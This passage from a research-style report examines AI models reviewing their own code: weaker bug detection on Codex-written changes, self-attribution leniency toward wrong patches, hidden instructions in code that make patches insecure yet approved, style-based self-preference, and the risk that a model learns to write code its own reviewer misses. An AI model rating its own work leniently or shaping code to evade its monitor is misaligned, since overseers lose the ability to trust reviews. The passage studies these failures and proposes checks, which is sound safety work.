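OpenAI's results on code are consistent with this. Its reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and the difference grew when the reviewer had less time to reason. Authors also acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. But Codex's bugs may be harder to find, and testing another company's reviewer on the same code would help settle this.

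A model's record of reviewing human code can therefore overstate how many of its own bugs it will catch. Suppose a model writes 100 changes, 10 of which contain a bug, and it catches 70% of human bugs but only 50% of its own. A developer who knew only the 70% figure would expect three bugs to get through, but five would.

#### Leniency towards its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured leniency by having models rate the same patches in different settings. When a fresh conversation presented the patch as someone's proposal, the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUC of 0.99. AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. It fell mostly because the models rated wrong patches higher. In another experiment,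 instructions hidden in the code made the patches insecure, and the model was five times as likely to approve its own work in one of the settings.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that GPT-5.4 scored 75.9% on the patches used to test Dockerless. Khullar and colleagues' patches were probably easier to tell apart, so the drop is more informative than the starting level.

Telling a model outright that it wrote the patch had little effect, typically changing ratings by less than half a point out of 10. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The simplest remedy is to move the code into a fresh conversation before asking the model to judge it. Ruan and colleagues did this in their selection experiment, so this kind of leniency can't explain why that experiment failed.

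Models show less favoritism when they don't know who wrote the code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's 63.4% and 64.2% of the time on the same problems. Much of the difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description at the top of a function), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. When the researchers made the style of the solutions uniform, no significant preference remained. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) likewise found only a negligible bias in GPT-4 towards its own code. The older models in that study tended to overrate code regardless of who wrote it.

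A fresh conversation and uniform code style can make the model less lenient, but they can't help it find bugs it doesn't understand. Tests, human reviewers and models from other families are more likely to catch such bugs.

#### Code that avoids its own reviewer

Trębacz also warns that a model could learn to write code in ways that its own reviewer doesn't catch. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex-written and human-written code, and reports that the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both. But fewer comments on Codex's code could mean that the code has improved or that its bugs have become harder for the reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to tell which. To check, people or a different model could review a random sample of the changes that the reviewer passed without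 comment.
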